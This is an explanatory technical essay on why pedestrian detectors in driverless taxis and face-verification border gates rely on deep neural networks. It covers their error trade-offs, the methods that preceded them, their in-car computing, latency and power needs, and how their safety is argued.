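# Deep learning in self-driving cars and face verification: why it is needed, what it costs to compute, and how its safety is assured

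## What the two systems do and what their mistakes cost

Self-driving cars and face verification both use computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. A fully self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving. Face verification checks whether two face images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, and border authorities use it to check passports. Both now depend on deep neural networks. These models consist of many layers of simple numerical units, and their behaviour comes from training on examples.

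The two example systems are the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi and a face gate at an airport border. The detector is a network that receives camera images many times a second and lists the people in them and where they are. It is part of the taxi's perception, the step that turns raw sensor data into statements about the world such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The gate photographs a traveller, compares the photograph with the portrait stored in the passport's chip, and either opens or sends the traveller to an officer.

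### How a network gets its behaviour

Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a neural network as a graph in which each node does a small calculation and passes the result on. In the book's smallest example, the first node computes 2x + 1 from an input x, and the second returns that value if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore computes max(0, 2x + 1), and 2 and 1 are its weights. A network for images takes pixel values as inputs and has millions of weights. Many of its layers apply the same small calculation to every region of the image, so they can respond to a pattern wherever it appears.

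A training program sets those weights automatically. For a pedestrian detector, people first draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of images. The program then runs the network on some of the images and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the boxes. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss (new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight) and repeats these steps a very large number of times.

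Training produces a program without readable rules. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs, an engineer cannot find and correct a faulty rule. She has to change the training data or the training procedure, then test whether the new weights have changed anything else. Albarghouthi points out that a network that recognises cats in pictures also cannot be proved correct in the way that Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short program computed the factorial. Turing could rely on the mathematical definition of the factorial, and no such definition exists for recognising a cat. Narrower properties can still be proved. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, and it is unrelated to face verification.

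A network's performance also depends on the examples it was trained on. The first weakness of driving networks listed in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) is that they often fail on data unlike their training data, such as rare or novel conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Examples might be the first snowfall for the taxi and a new lamp above the camera for the gate.

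### One camera frame in the taxi

Suppose the taxi is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A woman at the kerb, 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the taxi's path, starts to cross at 1.5 metres per second. This example uses invented figures to illustrate the usual stages.

1. **Detection.** The detector receives the frame and outputs a box around the woman, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score, say 0.86. Software discards boxes below a set score, and the choice of that score settles whether the taxi leans towards missing people or towards reporting people who are not there.
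2. **Tracking.** One frame holds no motion. The tracker matches the box to a box from a tenth of a second earlier, finds a shift of 15 centimetres and computes a walking speed.
3. **Prediction.** Another model assigns probabilities to what she may do next, perhaps 60% that she keeps walking and 40% that she stops.
4. **Planning.** The planner compares possible paths and speeds with those futures. At constant speed the taxi and the woman would reach the same spot in 2 seconds, so it chooses to brake.
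5. **Braking.** With a deceleration of 6 m/s² the taxi needs 10² / (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, to stop.

That leaves 11.7 metres, a little under 1.2 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take effect. Latency, the time from sensor capture to the system's output, uses up part of that time. Missed detections use up more. At ten frames a second, ten misses in a row delay the response by a full second.

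Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says it first maps an area in detail, down to kerbs and crosswalks, and the car then perceives, predicts and plans. The Jaguar version carries 29 cameras. It also has lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture, and radar, which measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The sensors can correct one another. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera picks up a stop sign that is really a reflection in a shop window, and lidar data help the system to work that out. The same account describes how the software, before changing lanes, keeps in memory a car that has disappeared behind a truck. When something limits a camera's view, Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar. The taxi may therefore still detect a pedestrian whom the camera network misses, although a dark figure half hidden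 by a van may be hard for every sensor to detect.

The five stages are partly a teaching device. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end architecture, in which one learned model does everything from processing images to driving. Waymo has moved partly in that direction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a second interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the taxi's own trajectories. The model still produces explicit objects as an intermediate step, and a separate validation layer on board checks the trajectories. The explicit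 objects help anyone who must judge safety, because testers can count the pedestrians the model detected, while a purely end-to-end model need not produce such a list.

Waymo maps an area before its taxis drive there, so they have a definite territory. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. For the pedestrian detector, this might be the streets of one mapped city, at up to 65 km/h, day and night, in rain but not in snow.

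### One traveller at the gate

*Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), from the European border agency Frontex, describes what happens at a gate. The traveller lays the passport on a reader, which checks the document and reads its chip. A camera takes a live picture, and software compares it with the portrait from the chip. The system may also query databases. A border guard watches from a monitoring station. The gate also has an operational design domain, which is roughly one cooperative person at a time with a readable chip passport. Frontex recommends manual checks for families with small children and requires them for a traveller who enters carrying a child.

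The deep networks sit in the comparison of the two pictures. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) gives the sequence: detect the face, align it, extract its features, match. da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, attaches numbers to these steps for a typical current system. A surveillance scene supplies about 2 million pixel values. The detector locates the face and five landmarks on it. Alignment moves the landmarks to standard positions in a small crop of 12,544 pixels, and the network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. That is one number for roughly every 4,000 values in the scene. (da Hora states this ratio for the aligned face, where it is far too high: 12,544 pixels to 512 numbers is about 25 to 1, or about 74 to 1 if each pixel has three colour values.)

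Training makes the network produce similar lists of 512 numbers for pictures of the same person. In FaceNet, an influential system that da Hora discusses, the loss compares three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. After enough triples, the distance between two lists can indicate whether the pictures show the same person, even for travellers whose faces were not in the training data.

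A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as arrows. If each face had only two numbers, a chip portrait at (3, 4) and a live picture at (4, 3) would score 24 / 25 = 0.96, while a stranger's picture at (4, −3) would score 0 against the same portrait. The gate declares a match when the score is above a threshold. Some systems, such as the one in *CipherFace* (2025), compute a distance instead and declare a match when it is below the threshold.

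Wherever the border authority sets the threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it accepts two different people as the same person, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. A false non-match occurs when it rejects two pictures of the same person, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, and lowering both requires a better network or better pictures.

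### Verification is not identification

The gate does verification, a one-to-one comparison. The traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the software tests that claim against a single portrait. Face identification is a one-to-many search, which compares the face in an image with many stored faces and has no claim to test. For example, *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for camera surveillance, compares faces from live video with a stored set of enrolled people and returns a match when the cosine similarity exceeds 0.35. The usual rule, according to *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022), is to compute the similarity with everyone in the database and select the person with the highest score. The system then returns that person's identity or "not recognised".

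The chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. In *A Tale of Two Errors*, Greg Fiumara, who evaluates fingerprint software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests one false match in 10,000 as a reasonable setting for unlocking a phone. If the comparisons were independent, searching a database of 10,000 strangers at that setting would have a 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, chance of producing at least one false match. Fiumara cautions that real search systems are considerably more complex than a series of one-to-one comparisons, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, a vendor's one-to-one error rate is weak evidence for the accuracy of a one-to-many system.

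### Who pays for each error

When the taxi misses a pedestrian, it may kill someone who never chose to ride in it. When it detects an obstacle that isn't there, it brakes hard, which jolts its passengers and may cause the car behind to run into it. Pavlitska and colleagues rate false obstacles as easier to control than missed objects because a driver may be able to regain control, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a driverless taxi. An operator can reduce unnecessary braking by raising the detector's confidence threshold, which makes the ride smoother but shifts risk from passengers and following traffic to pedestrians.

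At the border, admitting an impostor harms the public that the check exists to protect, and perhaps the real owner of the passport. A rightful traveller whom the gate refuses suffers delay and embarrassment, and sometimes misses a connection. When Fiumara returned to the United States, kiosk after kiosk failed to match him with his passport picture, until he found one in a corner where less light reflected off his shaved head. He lost a few minutes. The same error does more harm to someone whom the gates refuse on every trip, or whom an officer already regards with suspicion.

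In both systems, the more dangerous error is also harder to notice. A car that reacts to a phantom obstacle leaves a record of hard braking, and a traveller who is wrongly refused complains. But accepting an impostor looks the same as a legitimate crossing, and an undetected pedestrian doesn't appear in the list of detections, so these errors may leave no trace unless somebody is hurt. Operators who adjust their thresholds in response to complaints are therefore likely to make the dangerous errors more common.

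da Hora objects to this whole way of accounting. On da Hora's view the harm of face recognition begins before any error, when an institution replaces a face with a list of numbers and gives that list more authority than human recognition. Better accuracy cannot repair this, and the paper concludes that institutions should abandon the practice. The argument concerns whether to build a gate at all, and error rates cannot settle that. But one part of it holds even for readers who reject the conclusion: a refused traveller needs some way to contest the result, and an officer who simply defers to the score does not provide one.

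### Where the two cases differ

The taxi's system controls the car continuously. If it misses a person in one frame, it may detect them in the next, so single errors often do no harm. But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because a coat that blends into the background does so in all of them. The gate makes a single decision about each traveller. Allowing a second attempt helps a document's rightful holder after a bad picture, but it also gives an impostor another try.

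The pedestrian detector's difficulties come mostly from conditions such as rain and darkness, while the face gate also has to deal with people who try to fool it, such as a traveller using someone else's passport. Frontex notes that the usual false accept rate assumes passive impostors, who present their own face and make no effort to resemble anyone. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the gate resists a presentation attack, in which somebody shows the camera a false face such as a photograph or a mask. Impostors are a current concern at European borders, where the EU's Entry/Exit System, a digital register of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, has operated in full since 10 April 2026, according to eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* quotes an official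 report that credits the system with stopping impostors and document fraudsters. The taxi can be attacked too. Pavlitska and colleagues include in their threat analysis a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the vehicle as empty road.

The two systems also need a fallback, which takes over when the model fails or is unsure. In the example above, the taxi had a little over a second to respond. Waymo fits a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the first, and independent collision-avoidance systems that can brake if the primary system does not respond. The collision-avoidance systems matter more for the pedestrian detector, because a hardware check would not detect that a working network had confidently reported an empty road by mistake. At the border, the fallback is an officer, and the traveller can wait. Frontex rules out unsupervised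 gates. It found that one officer can typically watch three to ten gates, with an average of five in practice, and it advises watching for no more than 30 minutes at a stretch when travellers arrive without pause.

Neither system will be free of errors, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining errors are rare and mild enough for the intended use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and assurance is the work of justifying confidence in that conclusion. The safety case for the pedestrian detector must cover the whole operational design domain, including streets and weather not included in any test drive. The one for the gate must account for people trying to fool the gate, who will change their methods once they learn what the tests were.

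## Why hand-written rules were not enough

A programmer can write rules for a task when she can define the right output in terms of the numbers the program receives. Both example systems include such tasks. A formula gives the taxi's braking distance, and a mathematical check verifies the digital signature on a passport chip, so neither task needs a neural network. Detecting pedestrians and matching portraits do not meet this condition, because the program receives pixel values and nobody knows how to define a person in pixel values.

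### The specification problem

Suppose an engineer writes a rule that classifies any upright shape with a head, a torso and two legs as a pedestrian. It misses a wheelchair user, a child bending to pick up a ball and a man whose legs are behind a parked car, and it wrongly includes a life-size photo of a person on a bus-stop advertisement. She can add exceptions, but "behind a parked car" and "advertisement" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

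Rules for the face gate fail in much the same way. The obvious rule subtracts one photograph from the other, pixel by pixel, and counts them as a match if the differences are small. But a slight turn of the head changes most of the pixel values. Photographs of two strangers in the same pose and lighting may well differ less than two photographs of the same traveller taken eight years apart.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, attribute part of the difficulty to the car's surroundings. A driverless car works in an open context, an environment that keeps changing after the design is finished and that nobody can describe fully enough to specify the right behaviour for every set of conditions. They add that machine learning is often used because the inputs are messy and incomplete, and that the learned function adds uncertainty of its own.

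Training on examples avoids the need to write a definition of a pedestrian, but the people who label the images still have to decide what counts as one. They need to know whether to include a man on a scooter, and how much of a partly hidden person must be visible before they draw a box around her. If they disagree, the network is trained on inconsistent labels.

### Gradient histograms for pedestrians

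For years engineers designed measurements by hand, called features, that described an image more usefully than raw pixels, and let a simple program learn how to weigh them. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published an influential version of this approach for detecting pedestrians in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). In its usual configuration, the method examines a window of 64 by 128 pixels as follows.

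1. **Gradients.** For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same vertically. If the left and right neighbours are 50 and 90 and the upper and lower ones are both 60, the gradient is (40, 0), which indicates a vertical edge of strength 40.
2. **Histograms.** The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. In each cell it adds up the edge strengths in nine bins, one for every 20 degrees of direction.
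3. **Normalisation.** It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and rescales the numbers in each block, so that doubling the contrast changes nothing. The result is 105 blocks of 36 numbers, or 3,780 in all.
4. **Classification.** A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and reports a person if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The program then moves the window across the image and repeats the steps at several scales. Only the weights in step 4 come from training.

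The design suits standing people. Their outlines have a similar arrangement of edges whatever the colour of their clothes, and because the cells are coarse, a leg can shift by a few pixels without changing the histogram much. Dalal and Triggs found that the method separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing pedestrian database, so they assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

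But a single set of weights is a single template, and a person who is sitting or bending has edges in different places from that template. When a van hides a woman's legs, the sum loses their contribution, and the calculation can't distinguish hidden legs from absent ones. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2011), in *Pedestrian Detection*, ran sixteen detectors on six data sets and found the results disappointing for partly hidden pedestrians and at low resolution.

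Low resolution is a serious problem for the taxi. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels (a round figure for the arithmetic), a person 1.7 metres tall appears 1,700 / d pixels tall from d metres away. At 65 km/h, the top speed in the taxi's operational design domain, the car travels 22 metres in the 1.2 seconds before the brakes take effect, then 27 metres while braking at 6 m/s². It therefore has to detect the person from about 49 metres away, where the person appears 35 pixels tall. On a benchmark of video from a moving car, a new detector in 2013 lowered the mean miss rate for pedestrians taller than 30 pixels from 71% to 60%. This was a clear improvement, but still far from usable without a driver.

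Speed was also a problem. In *Monocular Pedestrian Detection*, Enzweiler and Gavrila (2009) tested detection methods on images from a vehicle in city traffic. Gradient histograms did best at higher resolutions and lower processing speeds, but a cascade of simpler brightness comparisons did better when the program had to run in nearly real time on smaller images.

### Eigenfaces and texture patterns

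The eigenfaces method, from around 1990, treats an aligned portrait as a long list of pixel values. The program averages many portraits, subtracts the average from each, and finds the directions in which the results vary most. Each direction looks like a ghostly face when displayed as an image. The program then reduces a new portrait to a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, each of which is the amount of one ghostly face to add to the average. Two portraits match if their lists are close.

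This is already a kind of embedding. Its weakness is that the directions of greatest variation may have nothing to do with identity. Suppose two pictures of one person, lit from the left and then from the right, differ by 60 grey levels at most pixels, while pictures of two people under the same lighting differ by 20. The method will place the two people closer together than the two pictures of the same person.

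Local binary patterns cope with some changes in lighting. The program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If the centre is 90 and the neighbours, read clockwise, are 120, 95, 60, 40, 85, 91, 130 and 88, the pattern is 11000110. Adding 30 to every pixel leaves the pattern unchanged. The program then counts how often each of the 256 possible patterns occurs in each region of the face and compares the counts. A uniformly brighter room therefore has little effect on the result, but a lamp at the side can reverse the order of neighbouring pixels, and a turned head moves the cheek into the region assigned to the nose.

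These methods were useful. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that error rates for frontal faces in controlled conditions had fallen a thousandfold over twenty years, and that many vendors had systems in use, including at borders. But lighting, expression, occlusion (something covering part of the face) and ageing still made the methods considerably less accurate. A border authority can control the lighting and ask travellers to take off their sunglasses, but it may still have to compare a traveller's face with a nine-year-old passport photo.

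### DeepFace

Facebook trained DeepFace on 4.4 million labelled photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 pictures of each, a collection that earlier researchers lacked. Taigman and colleagues first fitted a generic three-dimensional head to each face and used it to turn the face to the front. They then trained a nine-layer network with more than 120 million weights to name the person in the picture. Verification also has to work for people who are not among those 4,030, so they discarded the naming layer and used the numbers from the layer below it as a description of the face.

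In the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) test, a program has to say whether two photographs show the same person. The test uses 6,000 pairs drawn from 13,323 web photographs of 5,749 celebrities. A combination of several DeepFace networks answered correctly in 97.35% of cases, compared with 97.53% for people looking at the cropped faces.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from deep learning itself. The best earlier system that Taigman and colleagues list, which had learned from about 100,000 labelled pictures, scored 96.33%. Their other experiments suggest that data and depth both mattered. The network's error in naming people rose from 8.7% to 20.7% when it was trained on a tenth of the Facebook pictures, and to 13.5% when three layers were removed. The hand-built geometry used to align the faces also mattered. Without any alignment, accuracy on LFW dropped to 87.9%, below the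 91.4% that a simple texture-pattern classifier reached on the aligned faces.

### FaceNet and the three-picture loss

A year later Google removed most of the hand-built geometry. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used only a tight crop of the face and trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. They also dropped the detour through naming and trained the network on distances directly. For a triplet of an anchor picture a, a positive picture p (same person) and a negative picture n (a stranger), the loss is

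L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and 0.2 is the margin. The network scales every embedding to length 1.

Each FaceNet embedding has 128 numbers, but this example uses two to make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose that early in training the anchor is at (1, 0), the positive at (0.6, 0.8) and the negative at (0.8, −0.6).

- The squared distance from anchor to positive is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8.
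- The squared distance from anchor to negative is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.
- The loss is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The stranger is closer than the second picture of the same person, so training adjusts the weights to bring the second picture closer and move the stranger farther away. Suppose the second picture later lies at (0.8, 0.6) and the stranger at (0.6, −0.8). The distances are now 0.4 and 0.8 and the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

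After a while, most random triplets are like that, so Schroff and colleagues had to search for difficult ones. Always choosing the most similar stranger could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same output. This collapse can lower the loss, because when all distances are zero, every triplet has a loss of 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the example. The researchers found it helpful to use strangers who are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

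The results on LFW look like this, with accuracy converted into the approximate number of wrong answers among 6,000 pairs:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple texture patterns on DeepFace's aligned faces | 91.4% | 516 |
| Elaborate texture patterns | 95.17% | 290 |
| DeepFace, several networks combined | 97.35% | 159 |
| People, cropped faces | 97.53% | 148 |
| FaceNet, fixed crop | 98.87% | 68 |
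| FaceNet, with a face detector for alignment | 99.63% | 22 |

By the last row, LFW had almost no room left to measure improvement. Five of the 13 pairs that FaceNet wrongly rejected were mislabelled in LFW itself. The test's 6,000 pairs are also far too few to check a false match rate of one in 10,000, and its mostly professional photographs of celebrities differ from images of travellers at a gate. Schroff and colleagues report a weaker result on their own set of people not used in training. With the false match rate held at one in 1,000, the network design that had scored 99.63% on LFW recognised 87.9% of same-person pairs, a false non-match rate of about 12%.

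Accuracy also still depended on resolution. Shrinking the faces to 1,600 pixels, roughly 40 by 40, cut the share of same-person pairs recognised from 86.4% for large pictures to 37.8%. For a smaller network, increasing the training data from 2.6 million to 26 million pictures raised that share from 76.3% to 85.1%, but a further tenfold increase added only about one percentage point.

The improvement extended beyond LFW. NIST tested commercial algorithms for searching large collections of portraits and found that the best algorithm's share of failed searches fell from about 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, as developers adopted deep networks. These were one-to-many searches, so the figures do not transfer directly to a gate. But NIST was an outside evaluator and used its own pictures, so its results are better evidence of a general change than either company's.

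### From learned perception to learned driving

In driving, deep networks first replaced hand-designed features. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes designing these features as tedious, because engineers had to decide which colours, edges, shapes and textures a program should extract. A deep network learns these from the images instead. Networks improved steadily from 2010, and after about five years the best ones matched people at classifying images. They did so on a benchmark of whole pictures, which is an easier task than finding a 35-pixel pedestrian at dusk.

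NVIDIA went further in 2016 with a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. It learned from about 72 hours of recorded driving, using the human driver's steering as the right answer for each image, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. The developers therefore added views from cameras mounted to the left and right, paired with steering that would return the car to the centre. On a typical road test, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In 2022, Rueß and Burton still described the system as an exception to the usual separation between learned sensing and conventionally programmed planning.

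By 2025 and 2026 that separation had weakened. Tesla's end-to-end model and Waymo's partly merged one both learn much more than perception. The modular design still exists, and the risk analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues assumes separate stages for sensing, perception, planning and control.

A newer type, the vision-language-action model, takes in images and text and outputs driving actions, usually with an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives SimLingo and LMDrive as examples. Such a model can follow an instruction like "turn left after the petrol station", which no fixed menu of commands would cover. It also creates a hazard that older designs did not have, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. The good results that Yu and colleagues cite come from CARLA, a driving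 simulator with predefined routes and simulated road users. These results justify further study, but they are weak evidence of how the models would behave on a real street.

At each step from gradient histograms to vision-language-action models, engineers specify less by hand and leave more to be learned from data. An engineer using gradient histograms could at least tell which edges had raised the score. That is seldom possible with the newer designs, which also tend to need more computing power in the car.

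### When a task can do without a deep network

Whether a task needs deep learning usually depends on how the task is defined. On the evidence so far, labeling every pedestrian in an image does require a deep network. Avoiding driving into anything solid is a different task, and much of it can be done with geometry.

A program can take the points of a lidar scan, fit a surface to the road, discard the points within, say, 20 centimetres of it, group the rest into clusters, and brake if a cluster lies in the taxi's path. This requires no training and works just as well for a fallen mattress or an overturned cart as for a person, so it detects objects that may be missing from a trained detector's training data.

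The geometric program cannot anticipate that someone standing still may step into the road. In the earlier example the woman was already walking, and in 0.3 seconds she would have moved 45 centimetres, enough for a program that tracks clusters to react in time. If she were instead standing at the kerb looking at her phone, the program would treat her as a narrow upright object beside the road, much like a signpost. If the taxi slowed for every such object, it would crawl through the city, but if it ignored them all, it would lose the chance to slow down before she stepped out. The program may also brake for a cloud of steam or a hanging branch, and it cannot read a traffic light.

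Radar has a similar problem. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers produce false reflections. An engineer can program the software to ignore stationary reflections, but then it will also ignore a stalled car. Geometry is therefore a poor replacement for the pedestrian detector, though still a good check on it.

A more radical alternative is to change the environment. Driverless metro trains can run without recognising pedestrians where fences and platform doors keep people off the track. Taxis cannot rely on such barriers because they have to drive on public streets, which pedestrians also use.

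The usual alternative to face verification is a card with a PIN. A thief with three attempts at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, which is close to the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 that Fiumara suggested for phones. The owner can change a PIN after a leak, and the system holds no picture of anybody. A PIN also meets part of da Hora's objection, because no institution reduces a face to numbers.

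A PIN shows only that somebody knows the PIN. An employee can tell it to a colleague, who will then get in every time. That may be acceptable for an office door, but it defeats the purpose at a border, where an impostor may have borrowed the passport with the owner's cooperation and would borrow the PIN as well. An officer could compare the faces instead, but this takes staff and time and probably would not eliminate errors, since people gave 148 wrong answers on LFW.

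If the purpose does require recognising faces or pedestrians, the remaining test is to run a good classical method and a deep network on the same pictures, taken in the conditions in which the system will work, and compare their errors with thresholds set by the same policy. On city streets, the classical detectors of 2013 were so far behind that the deep network would almost certainly do better. At a passport gate with fixed lighting, a cooperative traveller and a recent portrait, the difference could be fairly small, and it would probably grow with the age of the passport.

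## Computing needs and their effect on safety

Deep learning can be computationally demanding when a developer trains the network, each time an operator runs it, and when someone checks that its results are good enough. Mathematical proof, the most thorough check, requires so much computation that it rarely covers a whole network as large as the taxi's. Only running the network has a deadline measured in milliseconds. An extra week of training delays the product, but the taxi travels farther before it brakes if its pedestrian detector takes an extra tenth of a second.

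### Training compared with running

Suppose the detector needs 100 billion operations (additions and multiplications) for each image. With 8 cameras each recording 30 frames a second, it needs 8 × 30 × 100 billion, or 24 trillion, operations a second.

Training takes more computation per image, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to find the slope of the loss for each weight. This roughly triples the work, to 300 billion operations per image. Fifty passes through 10 million labelled images would then take 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would perform as many in less than two hours of driving.

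At the gate, unlike in the car, training takes more computation than use. *FaceNet* describes a network with 140 million weights, its largest, that needs about 1.6 billion operations per picture. Checking one traveller requires two pictures, or 3.2 billion operations, and comparing two lists of 512 numbers adds only about a thousand more. A single training pass through 200 million pictures takes as much computation as checking 300 million travellers, whereas the EU's Entry/Exit System recorded 66 million crossings in six months.

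The time and money needed for training affect safety indirectly. If each round of retraining and testing is slow and expensive, a developer will be tempted to hold several corrections for one release, and cars will keep driving with known faults until then.

### What in-car computers can handle

The detector needs 24 TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, the unit makers use for the capacity of in-car computers. In 2016 it would have used all 24 TOPS that NVIDIA lists for the DRIVE PX 2. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* and *DRIVE Hyperion* and Mobileye's *EyeQ* give newer figures. *DRIVE Hyperion* describes a complete vehicle design with two of NVIDIA's Thor chips, and *EyeQ* describes the chips in Mobileye's driverless system.

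| Computer | Stated capacity (TOPS) | Share the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DRIVE PX 2 (2016) | 24 | 100% |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High, one chip | 34 | 71% |
| Mobileye Drive, four EyeQ6 High chips | 136 | 18% |
| NVIDIA Orin, one chip | 254 | 9% |
| NVIDIA Thor, one chip | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| NVIDIA Hyperion 10, two Thor chips | 2,000 | 1.2% |

On paper, the detector uses little of a current computer's capacity, but it is only one of many tasks. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) models cars that perform an average of 10 to 100 vision tasks on each of 8 to 16 cameras. Ten tasks as heavy as the detector would need 240 TOPS, nearly all of an Orin chip's capacity, although in practice such tasks share much of the network.

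The stated capacities are also maximums. For a related robot module, the Jetson T5000, NVIDIA gives 1,035 trillion 8-bit operations a second (TOPS), but only for "sparse" networks, in which a set share of the weights is zero. The car chip's stated figures are almost the same, so a buyer should ask whether the same condition applies. Mobileye argues that its chips need fewer TOPS because it designed them around its own software. That is plausible, but Mobileye has a commercial interest in saying so because its chips have lower TOPS figures. The fair way to compare the chips is to run the actual network on each one.

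Memory bandwidth can be the bottleneck even when a chip has plenty of TOPS. Thor moves at most 273 gigabytes a second between its memory and its processors. A vision-language-action model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so reading the weights once at that rate takes 51 milliseconds. Such a model usually rereads all its weights for every word it produces, so writing a 20-word explanation before it acts takes about a second. At 4 bits per weight, it would take a quarter of a second.

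### Latency and the slowest frames

Capacity is also a poor measure of latency. A computer that works in six stages of 33 milliseconds can deliver 30 results a second, but each result describes the street as it was about 200 milliseconds earlier.

At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), 100 milliseconds of extra latency adds about 2.7 metres to the distance a car travels before braking starts. Braking then takes another 60 metres at a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of a person, it is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 2.7) = 5.7 m/s, or about 20 km/h, when it hits them. At 65 km/h, the taxi's top speed, the same delay leads to a collision at 17 km/h. Pavlitska and colleagues list late perception as a separate hazard, and they assume that no driver could take over in time.

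In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues required a driving system to process a scene within 100 milliseconds, at least ten times a second, because the fastest human actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. This target is sensible, but it is not evidence that 100 milliseconds is safe. A person who isn't expecting an interruption takes about 850 milliseconds to react, but may compensate by noticing the danger earlier.

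Lin and colleagues then built a driving system from leading public programs and ran it on recorded street scenes. On a server with 16 ordinary processor cores, detecting objects took 7.15 seconds on average. A graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of simple calculations in parallel, cut this to 11.2 milliseconds.

The averages were misleading for another part of the system, the program that locates the car. On ordinary processors it took 40.8 milliseconds on average, well within the limit, but in the slowest 1 in 10,000 frames it took 294 milliseconds or more. At ten frames a second, such a frame would occur about every 17 minutes. Lin and colleagues therefore judge a system by its tail latency, the latency of its slowest frames. By this measure the complete system took 9.1 seconds on ordinary processors and 16.1 milliseconds with the best combination of accelerators. The 16.1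 milliseconds is partly an estimate, because their figures for custom chips come from earlier publications and simulations.

Frames may also take longest to process when delay is most dangerous. If the software runs a separate tracker for each object, a crowded crossing takes more computation than an empty road. An attacker might also cause delays, and Pavlitska and colleagues consider flickering lights as one way to do so. Engineers should therefore measure latency from the camera to the brake command in crowded scenes, with all the car's other programs running.

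### Power and heat

Lin and colleagues gave each of eight cameras its own copy of the computer. In the version that uses only GPUs, one copy draws 162 watts, so eight draw about 1,300. Storing a detailed map of the United States adds 110 watts. All of this power becomes heat, and removing every 100 watts of heat takes another 77 watts of air conditioning, which brings the total to about 2.5 kilowatts. They calculated that such a system could cut the range of an electric Chevrolet Bolt by as much as 12%. Custom chips reduced the loss to about 2%.

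For a taxi company, lost range is mainly an expense. Heat is more closely tied to safety because many chips slow down when they get too hot, which increases latency. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that a one-kilowatt computer without extra cooling would warm the passenger cabin by 10°C in a minute. A latency test on a cool morning may therefore miss this slowdown.

Newer computers do far more work per watt. NVIDIA rates its Thor developer kit for cars at 350 watts and gives a limit of 130 watts for the related robot module. Two of the car kits would draw up to 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with cooling by Lin's rule. A taxi's average consumption could be well below these ratings.

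According to Sudhakar and colleagues, the computers in one billion self-driving cars, each drawing 840 watts for an hour a day, would cause the same emissions as all the world's data centres did in 2018. Two Thor kits draw close to 840 watts. If nearly all vehicles were self-driving by 2050 and their workloads doubled every three years, chip efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the 2018 data-centre level. Sudhakar and colleagues found that it was doubling every 2.8 years.

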